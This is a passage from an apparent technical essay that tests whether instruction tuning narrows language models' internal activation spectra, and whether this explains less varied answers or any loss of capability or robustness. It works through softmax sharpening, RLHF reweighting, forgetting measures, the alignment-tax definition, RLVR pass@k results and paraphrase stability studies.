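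Existing results suggest that the variety of a model's answers and the variety of its computation can change differently. Li and colleagues found that RankMe rose in Tülu 3.1 after SFT, whereas Liu found that SFT slightly reduced the variety of Tülu 3's answers. Zhao and colleagues found almost the same effective rank in each layer of OLMo 2 before and after SFT, though their uncentred index could have missed a moderate change. SFT still made OLMo 2 7B worse at following a stated distribution. Neither comparison is a clean test, because different researchers measured the computation and the answers, using different prompts.

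### Sharper probabilities from the same computation

A small example shows that answers can narrow with no internal loss at all. The scores that a model gives to possible next tokens are called logits. To turn logits $z_i$ into probabilities, the model applies the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose that only three tokens are possible, and that tuning doubles every logit.

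| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |

The entropy falls by almost half. Yet doubling the stored vectors the model uses to score tokens is enough to double the logits, and it leaves the activations in every layer unchanged. The spectrum of the matrix of these vectors also keeps its shape, so no internal direction is lost.

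Moderate sharpening of this kind at each token can make whole answers much more repetitive, because the effect compounds over the length of the answer. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.67 at each step of a ten-token answer, about 2 per cent of samples will follow the most likely token throughout. At 0.87, this rises to about 24 per cent.

Tuning seems to sharpen a model's output probabilities. Liu measured an average entropy per token of 1.175 nats in a base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. Proskurina and colleagues found lower entropy over the answer options after tuning in all nine comparisons, often with little change in accuracy. For Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, entropy as a share of its maximum fell from 0.430 to 0.131, while accuracy went from 71.8 to 71.7 per cent. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its entropy fell from 0.268 to 0.076, even though the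 base and tuned models chose the same answer on at least 1,104 of 1,200 questions. Scaling up the logits would have this effect, since it makes the leading answer more probable without changing which answer leads.

He and Cao found that the singular values scaled by a nearly constant factor, but they did not measure the stored token vectors, so their finding is not direct evidence that the logits were scaled.

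### Reweighting answers by reward

The objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a second route to narrow answers. It maximises the expected reward $r(x,y)$ minus a KL penalty with strength $\beta$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

To find the best distribution of answers, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

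where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. DPO solves the same formula for the reward, which gives the score $\hat r$ in the DPO loss plus $\beta\ln Z(x)$. This extra term cancels when the loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's.

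Small differences in reward can have large effects. For example, if four answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, their probabilities become 35, 31, 21 and 13 per cent with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=0.1$, the first two have probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent and the others have almost none, so the entropy falls from 1.39 nats under the reference model to 0.61. The formula involves only probabilities and rewards, so we cannot infer from it whether the network uses more, fewer or the same number of internal directions to reach this optimum.

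Scaling the logits is a special case. If the reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the reference probability, the optimum is proportional to the square of that probability. For one-token answers, this is equivalent to doubling the logits. Human raters who prefer familiar-sounding answers would have roughly this effect on a model.

The formula also fits the finding about wrong answers. Because RLVR rewards all correct answers equally, the optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative shares stay the same. If the reference model uses two correct methods in a ratio of two to one, the optimal model does too. Variety is lost only because right answers become more likely relative to wrong ones. Actual training may narrow answers further, because it uses a limited number of samples, which may not include a rare correct method.

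Some researchers blame the KL penalty itself for the loss of diversity. Choraria and colleagues cite work to this effect, and Liu cites a proof that training with this penalty can produce "preference collapse" even with a perfect reward model. These claims are compatible with the earlier point that the penalty limits narrowing, because they use a different comparison. Without any penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the answers with the highest reward, so the penalty preserves variety. But it also makes probabilities depend exponentially on reward, and another penalty might preserve more. The strength of the penalty alone does not determine how much diversity is lost. According to Liu, Zephyr and Tülu 3 both used $\beta=0.1$ in preference training, yet the average number of groups fell by 1.27 in Zephyr and by 0.15 in Tülu 3.

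### Answers that the base model did not favour

A defender of the inference can reply that real tuned models do more than scale their logits. Multiplying logits by a positive number never changes their order, so scaling alone would leave the base model's most likely answer unchanged. In Ansari's data, the most likely number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. The base version of Gemma 3 4B was slightly more likely to give 5 than any other number, while the tuned version almost always gave 17.

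The broader patterns are also only partly consistent with scaling. Multiplying the logits by a factor raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power of that factor. At the median, base models answered 1 about 0.32 times as often as an average number between the two ends of the range. A factor of 8 would reduce this ratio to about 0.0001, so scaling could explain why tuned models almost never answer 1. But base models answered 10 and 20 slightly more often than an even share (1.12 times), while tuned models answered them only 0.06 times as often as an even share. Scaling would have strengthened the base models' preference for these round numbers rather than reversed it.

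Temperature provides another test, because sampling at temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$. A temperature of 2 would exactly undo a doubling of the logits. When Liu raised the temperature of the tuned Qwen3-14B to 1.5, the share of questions with a single group was still 38 per cent, down from 62 per cent at 0.3. Tuning had therefore either scaled the logits by a factor of more than 1.5 or had some other effect as well.

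The sharpness of a model's probabilities can also depend on the prompt. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B, the gap between the two logits was 6.5. When they told it to choose A 70 per cent of the time, the gap grew to 14.75, although a 70/30 split needs a gap of only 0.85. Producing that split from a gap of 14.75 would require a temperature of about 17. A fixed scale factor is the same for every prompt, so the difference between the two gaps must arise from the activations. GPT-4o has no public base model, so this result cannot show how much of the effect is due to tuning.

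Part of the reordering may come from differences in the prompts. Ansari's base models received two worked examples, while the tuned models received a chat format with the start of the answer filled in. The base probabilities were also often nearly even, so a small change in the logits could change which number ranked first. In the base Gemma, 5 had a probability of 0.060 and 17 had 0.031. Raising the logit of 17 by about 0.7 would have put it first, and scaling could then have produced much of the remaining change. Neither the prompts nor the close probabilities explain the consistent avoidance of round numbers, which suggests that tuning taught the models something about which numbers look random.

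So the reply is right that output narrowing probably comes in part from changes earlier in the network, but activations can change without losing directions. Suppose tuning doubles every final activation vector and adds a constant vector $b$, so $h$ becomes $2h+b$. Neither change affects the centred effective rank, but the constant vector can reorder the answers. If $b$ adds 4 to the second logit in the earlier example, the logits go from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 6 and 0 after doubling and adding $b$. The second answer's probability then rises from 24 to 88 per cent, and the entropy falls to 0.38 nats.

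This example is artificial, because $b$ would favour the same token after every prompt, whereas a tuned model favours 17 only when someone asks for a number. A realistic push has to depend on the prompt, and such a push could add directions to the activations as easily as remove them.

Tuned models also seem to keep much of the information that is missing from their repeated answers. Jang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a list of 20 draws in one answer, instead of one draw at a time. The tuned model came within 0.10 of the target distribution on all five tasks, and the base model did so on three. GPT-4o's average distance from the target was 0.52 for single draws and 0.03 for lists. Writing a list is easier because each draw can depend on the earlier ones, which lets the model balance them. Still, a model that could no longer represent a 70/30 split internally could not have produced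 one this way.

### Measurements that would separate the two accounts

Instruction tuning might make answers less varied by sharpening or reweighting output probabilities while leaving the internal computation as varied as before, or it might do so by removing internal directions. Answers would become repetitive in either case, so sampling more of them cannot show which explanation is correct.

A researcher could first measure how much of the narrowing a single scale factor explains. They could give both models the same texts, raise the tuned model's temperature until its average entropy per token matches the base model's, and then compare the two models' probabilities on new texts. If the probabilities are nearly the same, scaling is enough to explain the narrowing. A change in activations or a reweighting would have to explain any remaining difference.

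The next step would be to find where in the model the narrowing occurs. The two models in a matched pair have activations of the same width, so researchers can pass the tuned model's final activations through the base model's output stage (the last normalisation and the stored token vectors). If the probabilities become as spread out as the base model's, the narrowing occurs in the output stage. If they stay narrow, it occurs earlier in the model. The hybrid would also have to produce sensible text, because swapping parts can break a model, as happened when He and Cao replaced singular vectors on only one side of a matrix.

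The best test for a change earlier in the computation is to measure the effective rank of centred activations at each layer while both models process the same large, varied set of texts. The interpolated OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models would suit this test. If effective rank stays level while the answers become less varied as $\alpha$ rises, the narrowing does not depend on a loss of directions. If effective rank and answer variety fall together, that would support the second account, but they could still be separate effects of the same update.

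An intervention could test whether less varied activations cause less varied answers. Where the tuned model's activations vary less than the base model's along certain directions, a researcher could restore the base model's values along only those directions. If the reduced variation causes the repetition, the answers should become more varied. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen directions should have much less effect. The restored model should also still follow instructions. Otherwise, the intervention may have just turned it back into the base model, and the added variety would be weak evidence of a causal link.

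## Whether lower spectral diversity costs capability

Premise 4 holds for capability only if instruction tuning reduces some capability and lower spectral diversity causes that loss. A tuned model could lose abilities for other reasons, such as training overwriting facts that the new data never used.

### Whether tuned models lose abilities

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) reviews attempts to measure how much capability a model loses when it is made safer, which the term "alignment tax" began as an informal name for. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found small losses on standard language tasks after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lin and colleagues (2024) found that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between reward and earlier abilities. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety training hurt reasoning more than other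 skills.

All of these are changes in average scores, which can hide a lot. If a model forgets a tenth of the answers it knew and learns as many new ones, its accuracy stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They defined forgetting, $F$, as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. Backward transfer is the reverse. Lucky guesses inflate both, so they subtract an estimate of the effect. For a test with $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$,

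$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\Big(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\;0\Big).$$

The fraction estimates how many questions the earlier model guessed correctly, and the last factor is the later model's error rate. If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent on a four-option test and no wrong answer becomes right, raw forgetting is 10 per cent and corrected forgetting is 8. (The paper gives about 6 for these accuracies, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

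Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting in the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 models across 12 benchmarks. The losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Larger models forgot less. The estimated losses may be too high because they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a question that a model gets right half the time can count as forgotten even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Their correction for guessing misses such cases because it assumes that a model either always answers a question correctly or guesses evenly among the options. They also warn that a model may retain a "forgotten" answer but no longer produce it in response to the prompt.

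Instruction tuning probably causes a small loss of capability, limited to some areas. The loss affects tasks about culture but not mathematics, so it looks more like a result of what the training data contained than of a general shortage of internal directions.

Forgetting also depends on the training method. *CapTrack* (2026) adapted models to legal and medical work and found that DPO caused much less forgetting than instruction fine-tuning. When DPO followed instruction fine-tuning, it recovered some of what the model had lost. In Tülu 3.1, however, effective rank rose under both SFT and DPO. The two results come from different models and data, but if rank moves in the same direction under both methods, that direction can't explain why one causes more forgetting.

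### A geometric definition of the tax

According to Young, researchers had measured the alignment tax for years without defining it mathematically. Young's definition applies to the activations in one layer and has three ingredients:

- A unit vector $v$ represents safety. The further training moves the activations along $v$, the safer the model's behaviour.
- A unit vector $c$ represents each capability. It is the direction in which a small shift in activations improves performance on that capability fastest.
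- A budget $B$ is the length of the largest shift $\delta$ that the KL penalty allows.

The safety gain is then the inner product $\langle v,\delta\rangle$, and the change in capability is $\langle c,\delta\rangle$. If $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and $c$, the largest safety gain compatible with a capability change of $\Delta_C$ is

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

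This curve is part of an ellipse, and Young proves that training can in principle reach every point on it. The tax rate $\tau$ is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies in the space spanned by the capability vectors. For a single capability, $\tau=\cos^2\alpha$. Training that leaves every capability unchanged can still improve safety by $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, so at a tax rate of 0.25 it can achieve 87 per cent of the maximum gain.

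The tax rate measures overlap, not capability loss. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give $\tau=0.25$, but if training uses the whole budget on safety, capability changes by $B\cos\alpha$, a gain of $0.5B$ at 60 degrees and a loss of $0.5B$ at 120. Young describes $\tau=1$ as meaning that any safety gain requires a capability loss. For a single capability, the formula implies this only when the two vectors point in opposite directions, since $\tau$ is also 1 when they point the same way and safety and capability improve together.

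Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Some overlap between capabilities and safety comes from the tasks themselves. For instance, persuasive writing and manipulative writing may draw on the same skills, and a larger model would not separate them. The rest is accidental and arises because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. If $m'$ capabilities overlap with safety only by accident, and their directions are random, they add about $m'/d$ to the tax rate in a layer of width $d$, so this part of the tax shrinks as models get wider.

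The theory assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to linear directions in activation space, and that training shifts the activations only slightly. Young reports no experiments, and does not count the theory's agreement with earlier findings as evidence, because many other theories would also fit those findings.

To apply the definition to instruction tuning, a researcher would replace $v$ with a direction for following instructions and estimate the capability directions in the base model. They would then measure how far the activations moved between the base and tuned models, and check whether $\langle c,\delta\rangle$ predicts the change in each benchmark score. The assumption of a small shift would be least plausible in the final layers, where Zhao and colleagues found by far the largest movement after SFT.

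Even a successful test would not support premise 4. Young replaces the shift for each text with the average shift over all texts. Adding one fixed vector to every activation does not change the centred effective rank. Under this theory, tuning could therefore reduce capability without reducing spectral diversity.

The term $m'/d$ is the part of Young's paper closest to premise 4. If tuning confined a model to fewer directions, and this worked like a reduction in $d$, unrelated abilities would interfere more. With 40 accidental overlaps, the term would rise from about 0.01 at a width of 4,096 to 0.1 at a width of 400. But Young's $d$ is the width of the layer, which tuning doesn't change, and it would take an experiment to show that effective rank can replace it in this term.

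### Few attempts and many attempts

The best case for a real cost comes from RLVR, the one stage at which effective rank fell in Tülu 3.1. Li and colleagues tested the model on AMC-23, a set of problems from American mathematics competitions, and scored it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. They drew $N=512$ answers to each problem. If $c$ of them were correct, their estimate for that problem was

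$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers from the 512 includes a correct one.

After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than its starting point at pass@16 but lower at pass@256, where an intermediate checkpoint also outscored it. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search. Their starting point had already been through SFT and DPO, so the experiment compares two tuned models and doesn't show whether the final model lost coverage relative to Llama 3.1.

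A gain at 16 attempts and a loss at 256 is what we would expect if RLVR traded variety for reliability, but it can also arise without any change in rank. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the pattern to polarisation, in which RLVR makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others. For example, if a model solves two test problems with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 per attempt, and training changes these to 0.5 and 0.001, the expected share of problems solved rises from 35% to 51% with 16 independent attempts at each but falls from 96% to 61% with 256.

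| Average over two problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| After training | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

With 256 attempts, the earlier model nearly always solves both problems, while the later one usually fails on the second. The calculation uses only success probabilities, so it doesn't show why the later model is less likely to solve the second problem. The cause might be a loss of internal directions, a change in the output layer, or a tendency to start every solution the same way.

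*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a different explanation for the loss at high $k$, also without appealing to rank. Its experiments restricted updates to problems that the model could not solve at first, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256, with progressively larger declines. Even under ordinary RLVR, some problems that had been out of reach became solvable. The loss may therefore come from continuing to train on problems the model has already mastered. Measuring effective rank in both kinds of run would help test whether it determines coverage, because it could not if it fell regardless of whether pass@256 went up or down.

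*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gains in reasoning from RLVR lie mainly in rank-1 components of the weights, each of which acts along a single direction, and that these components do not maintain the model's other knowledge. This does not show whether the model lost any earlier abilities, because a gain can be concentrated in one direction while all the others stay in place.

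Less varied output is also a poor proxy for lost capability. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) found that fine-tuning generally lowered the entropy of answers but nearly tripled the correlation between entropy rate and variety of meaning.

### Deleting directions from the activations

Correlations between rank and performance don't show whether one causes the other, so experiments that remove directions are stronger evidence. The ablation by Li and colleagues, described earlier for OLMo-2-7B, gave a similar result in Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. With all directions intact, Pythia-1B scored 0.838 on SciQ, a set of science questions. Keeping only the 10 directions of highest variance lowered the score to 0.225, slightly worse than guessing, and keeping the top 50 gave 0.318. Removing the top 10 and keeping the rest gave 0.849.

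So the smaller model also needs many directions. But for three reasons, the experiment doesn't show that every fall in effective rank does some harm.

First, the damage was extreme. Keeping only 10 directions limits the effective rank to at most 10 and discards everything the model represents in other directions. The largest well-documented fall after tuning averaged 23 per cent, in the outer part of the residual stream in Guda's eight pairs. A test that removes almost everything is weak evidence about the effects of a loss that size.

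Second, effective rank can fall even when no direction disappears. Suppose that 10 strong directions share half of the variance and 1,000 weak ones share the other half. The effective rank is 200. If tuning triples the variance along the strong directions, the effective rank drops to about 55, although the weak directions carry the same information as before. Deleting the strong directions would raise it to 1,000. The ablation included removing the top 10 directions, which makes a heavy-tailed spectrum more even, yet accuracy changed by no more than 0.011 in any of the six models. If effective rank itself determined capability, a large rise in it should have improved accuracy.

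Third, the researchers deleted the directions after training, so the rest of the network could not adjust. During tuning, the activations and the layers that read them change together, so a model that loses a direction gradually can move the information elsewhere.

A closer test of premise 4 would remove the weakest directions in the spectrum in small steps to find where accuracy begins to fall. It would also compare them with random directions, since some weak directions may matter far more than others.

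### Pretraining improves models while rank falls

Effective rank can fall during pretraining without a loss of capability. Li and colleagues found that effective rank in the Pythia and OLMo models collapsed briefly early in pretraining, then expanded two- to threefold, and then contracted over a long period.

Li and colleagues linked the expansion to memorising short phrases. They compared each model's predictions with those of a lookup model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training corpus and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 72 per cent of these runs were at most four tokens long. The match between the two models' predictions peaked near the end of the expansion. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came later, while effective rank was falling. Li and colleagues attribute this improvement to learning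 to use longer stretches of context. Accuracy on SciQ improved in both phases.

Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe in all six reported models, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89. This doesn't show that lower rank improves accuracy, because the checkpoints come from single training runs, in which accuracy tends to rise with time. Anything that falls over most of a run will correlate negatively with accuracy, whether or not it affects accuracy. The correlations show only that lower rank is compatible with large gains in accuracy.

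The simplified mathematical model of pretraining mentioned earlier suggests how this can happen. The network first learns to separate common tokens, and its activations spread out. It learns to separate rare tokens later. Because it has fewer dimensions than tokens, it encodes the new distinctions largely along directions that are already strong. Those directions grow faster than the rest, so effective rank falls while the network learns to tell more tokens apart.

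Instruction tuning may work differently. Pretraining keeps supplying varied text throughout the contraction, whereas tuning uses far less data, and that data is less varied. The same fall in an index could therefore reflect better organisation during pretraining but lost information during tuning.

### Steeper spectra and better models

One group has found evidence that models with steeper spectra perform better, and also evidence that they perform worse. Liu, Paquette and Sous report in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* (2025) that the decay exponent of activations rises from layer to layer and during fine-tuning, and that larger exponents, which mean less even spectra, were associated with better generalisation. These results support premise 2, at least for the fine-tuning studied, but count against premise 4.

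In *Spectral Lens*, the same three researchers (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) then found evidence in favour of flatter spectra. They trained many language models from scratch, the largest with 3.57 billion parameters. Within each architecture, they varied the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each weight update. Early in training, they fitted the exponent to a middle stretch of the spectrum, such as the 100th to 200th eigenvalues in 12-layer models. They then counted the tokens each run needed to reach a fixed loss.

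Runs with flatter early spectra reached the target with fewer tokens. The rank correlation between spectral steepness and tokens needed averaged 0.97 within families of 12-layer models and 0.95 in models with 36 or 48 layers. Each 36-layer family covered only four batch sizes, so a perfect ordering within one family would occur by chance 1 time in 24. The 12-layer families covered six, which reduces the odds to 1 in 720. Agreement across many families is harder to attribute to chance. However, batch size may have affected the spectrum and the speed of learning separately, and the signal was weak or inconsistent outside the deepest layers.

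The two findings need not conflict, because one concerns how well a model generalises and the other how quickly it learns during early pretraining. At that stage, a flat middle stretch may indicate that a network is learning many features at once, which is useful when it still has most of them to learn. Instruction tuning happens much later, after pretraining.

*Spectral Lens* also reports that training runs that reached the same loss with different batch sizes had systematically different activation spectra. If two networks can predict text equally well with different spectra, a difference between the spectra of a base model and its tuned version is not in itself a sign that either is less capable.

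### Cutting weak directions out of an update

In some experiments, removing directions improved a model's behaviour with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of three instruction-tuned models on classification tasks that offer a misleading shortcut. In one task, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer is more likely to be "yes" when the two sentences share many words. A model that relies on this overlap does well on typical pairs and badly on the exceptions. Sun and Troitskii measured this reliance by the gap in accuracy between the majority group, where the shortcut works, and the minority group, where it fails.

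They then took the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning,

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}},$$

and kept only its strongest singular directions. No retraining was necessary. In all 12 combinations of model and task, they found a cut that narrowed the gap by between 23 and 68 per cent and cost less than two points of accuracy. The best cuts kept only 5 to 20 per cent of the directions. (The abstract claims reductions of up to fivefold, but 68 per cent is about threefold.) They report the most favourable cut in each case, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

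The result depended on which directions were kept, not just how many. In toxic comment detection, keeping the weakest directions instead of the strongest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank. Keeping a random selection gave results in between. LoRA left the gap close to its original size at every rank Sun and Troitskii tried. They suggest that unrestricted training puts broad patterns in the strongest directions and less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, in the weak ones. With LoRA, both kinds of pattern have to share the same few directions.

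A simpler explanation is that cutting an update moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, when it had not learned the shortcut. This clearly happened in one control. Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review, so that the marker gave away the answer, then tested the fine-tuned model on reviews where the marker did not. As they cut more of the update, accuracy rose from about 0.51 to 0.87, the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. In the other tasks the gap narrowed while accuracy stayed level, which suggests that cutting removed the shortcut more selectively, but Sun and Troitskii accept that partial reversion may have contributed there too.

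The result bears on premise 4 more narrowly than it might seem. Adding a low-rank update to a matrix does not generally make the matrix low-rank, so these cuts may not have lowered the model's effective rank. They do show that some directions acquired in fine-tuning reduce performance, and a count of directions includes those equally with the rest.

### Tuned models as a starting point

If tuning used up some internal resource that learning depends on, later training should go worse from a tuned model than from its base model. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes how the Intern-S1 Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory chose between the base and instruction-tuned versions of existing open models as starting points for a large scientific model.

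One experiment compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small model by fine-tuning each, either directly or after a further round of pretraining. The two versions performed similarly on most benchmarks. The instruction-tuned version had an advantage only in coding, perhaps because its first tuning had taught it something new there. The results don't suggest that instruction tuning had damaged the model's capacity to learn.

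The team also worried that a tuned model's narrower outputs would hinder reinforcement learning, which depends on trying different answers. On mathematics prompts, entropy at the start of reinforcement learning was 0.19 for the model built from the base version and 0.15 for the one built from the tuned version. They judged, based on experience rather than a reported comparison of final results, that adjusting the training settings could usually make up for such a gap. The tuned version had gone through more pretraining before the measurement, which may have restored some variety, so a model taken straight from tuning could start lower.

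Harmon and colleagues studied further training of both base and tuned models, though not in a controlled comparison. Reasoning training greatly improved base models in mathematics and logic. For tuned models, small datasets changed little and large ones had mixed effects. A tuned model has already made some of the available gains and has less room to improve, so these weaker results are not clear evidence of lost capacity. A fair test would compare final scores after the same training, as the Intern-S1 Team did.

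The best evidence for such a loss is still the older result from Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on one narrow task made representations less useful for other tasks. Neither study of later training measured effective rank, so even if tuned models had done clearly worse, we would not know whether lower rank was the cause.

### How much premise 4 can claim

The evidence firmly supports premise 4 for capability only when the loss of diversity is severe. A model confined to a few dozen directions cannot answer simple science questions, but ordinary instruction tuning does not seem to come near that point. It is unknown whether a moderate fall in effective rank helps or hurts capability, and the effect probably depends on which directions weaken and what the model used them for. The most specific claim still worth testing is that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model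 can solve in many attempts because it compresses the activations. So far, the only evidence for this claim is that the two changes occurred together in one model.

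## Whether lower spectral diversity costs robustness

The other half of premise 4 is that less varied computation costs robustness. People use this word for at least three abilities, and a model can have one and lack another:

- A model is stable under rewording if it gives the same answer to the same question in different words.
- It is robust to a shift of data if it still performs well on inputs unlike its training data.
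- It resists unusual constructions if it handles less common sentence structures, such as the passive, about as well as plain ones.

A loss of internal diversity would not affect all three in the same way. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, defines a model's instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation of its score across several wordings of one task. A model that labelled every passage "relevant" would have a sensitivity of zero. So a network whose activations were the same for every prompt would be perfectly stable under rewording, but useless because it would respond to every prompt in the same way.

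### Stability under rewording

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* compares the base and tuned models in eight matched pairs. Guda made the 16 versions of each question by combining four changes: a paraphrase, a phrase that restricts the answer, a cluttered preamble and an instruction about format. He measured how far the paraphrase alone moved the activations in D, the few directions along which the prompts differ most. The effect size was at most 0.063 in every tuned model and as high as 0.26 among the base models.

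An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, so even the most sensitive base model responded only weakly to paraphrase. Only Gemma 27B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 72B were noticeably sensitive before tuning. The other models responded little both before and after tuning. These effects were measured in activations, so they do not show whether any model changed its answers.

Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, tested how consistently models answer reworded prompts. They compared LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, with ten versions tuned on different instruction datasets. On MMLU, with three wordings of the instruction, the gap between the best and worst accuracy was 1.6 points for the base model and 0.2 to 1.1 points for the tuned ones. Results on factual statements were mixed, with the base model's predictions agreeing across 81.9 per cent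 of paraphrases and the tuned models' across 80.5 to 84.8 per cent. The base and tuned models received different prompts, which may explain some of the differences.

The tuned models still responded to differences in their input. On classification tasks where negating a sentence should change the answer, all ten were more consistent than the base model, scoring 42.8 to 51.9 per cent against its 42.3. Fierro and colleagues also measured how much more similar a model's activations were for paraphrases than for sentences with different meanings. This gap widened in all ten models on two datasets and in eight of them on a third. A general collapse would have closed the gap by making the activations for all sentences similar.

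These results support the earlier point that tuning can remove variation without removing ability. If the prompts are several wordings of several questions, the covariance of the activations splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Sigma=\Sigma_{\text{questions}}+\Sigma_{\text{wordings}}.$$

The first part is the covariance of the questions' average activations, and the second is the covariance of activations across wordings of the same question, averaged over questions. Suppose ten directions distinguish the questions, with a variance of 1 each, and 100 others vary only with the wording, with a variance of 0.05 each. The effective rank is about 41. If tuning reduces the wording variance to 0.01 per direction, the effective rank falls to about 17, even though the model still distinguishes the questions as well as before.

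Guda's data fit this account only loosely. Gemma 27B was the only pair in which $k_D$ rose, yet it also became less sensitive to paraphrase. A model can therefore become more stable without using fewer directions near its prediction.

Fierro and colleagues suggest that tuned models become more stable because instruction datasets contain many wordings of the same kind of request. But Choi found that training on a single wording can have a similar effect. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models with one fixed instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with other wordings of that instruction. Sensitivity to wording fell by 54 to 71 per cent in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was much less sensitive to begin with and showed no reliable change.

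The scoring method also mattered. On a product-search task, the largest model seemed to become more sensitive after fine-tuning when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible labels. Formatting errors cannot explain the difference, because over 99.8 per cent of the free answers were valid labels. Choi's experiments cover fine-tuning on one task, which is much narrower than instruction tuning.

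### Beliefs under challenge

Rewording is a mild test because it gives a model no reason to change its answer. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) studies what happens when a user disputes the answer. It begins with how secure a belief is in the model's internal state. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but its belief about Oslo is less secure if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

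For a statement $P$ that the model believes, they define graded belief stability as

$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of } x},$$

where $x$ runs over the other statements that the model does not disbelieve and $t$ is a threshold for belief. They estimated the probabilities with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and labels a statement true, false or neither. For $\Pr(P\mid x)$, the probe read the activations for the sentence "Given $x$, $P$."

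One study tested 12 instruction-tuned models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. A statement's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

So the sharper probabilities of tuned models do not guarantee that their beliefs will remain stable when challenged. But these results do not show whether instruction tuning makes beliefs more or less stable, because they compare beliefs within tuned models. Dies and colleagues also did not relate stability to effective rank. Their measure could be applied to a base model and its tuned version, but both would need the same threshold $t$. They set $t$ separately for each model and subject, at the lowest probability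 of any statement that the probe classes as a belief, so one weakly held belief would lower the threshold and make all the others look more stable.

The evidence on rewording goes against premise 4. When a prompt is reworded, tuned models are usually at least as stable as their base models, even where their activations vary less. If a model keeps giving the same answer, its uncertainty is harder to estimate by sampling, but that is a separate problem from sensitivity to wording.

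### Performance under a shift of data

Li and colleagues studied shifted data by starting SFT from successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. They trained each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations between people and an assistant. They then measured the loss on new examples from the same set and on Alpaca Farm, a different set of instructions and responses. The later checkpoints had a higher RankMe. After SFT they fitted Anthropic-HH better, but their loss on Alpaca Farm was higher. Premise 4 predicts the opposite, since the models with more spectral diversity should have coped better with the change of data. (The caption of the relevant figure describes performance on Alpaca Farm as levelling off, which would be a weaker result.)

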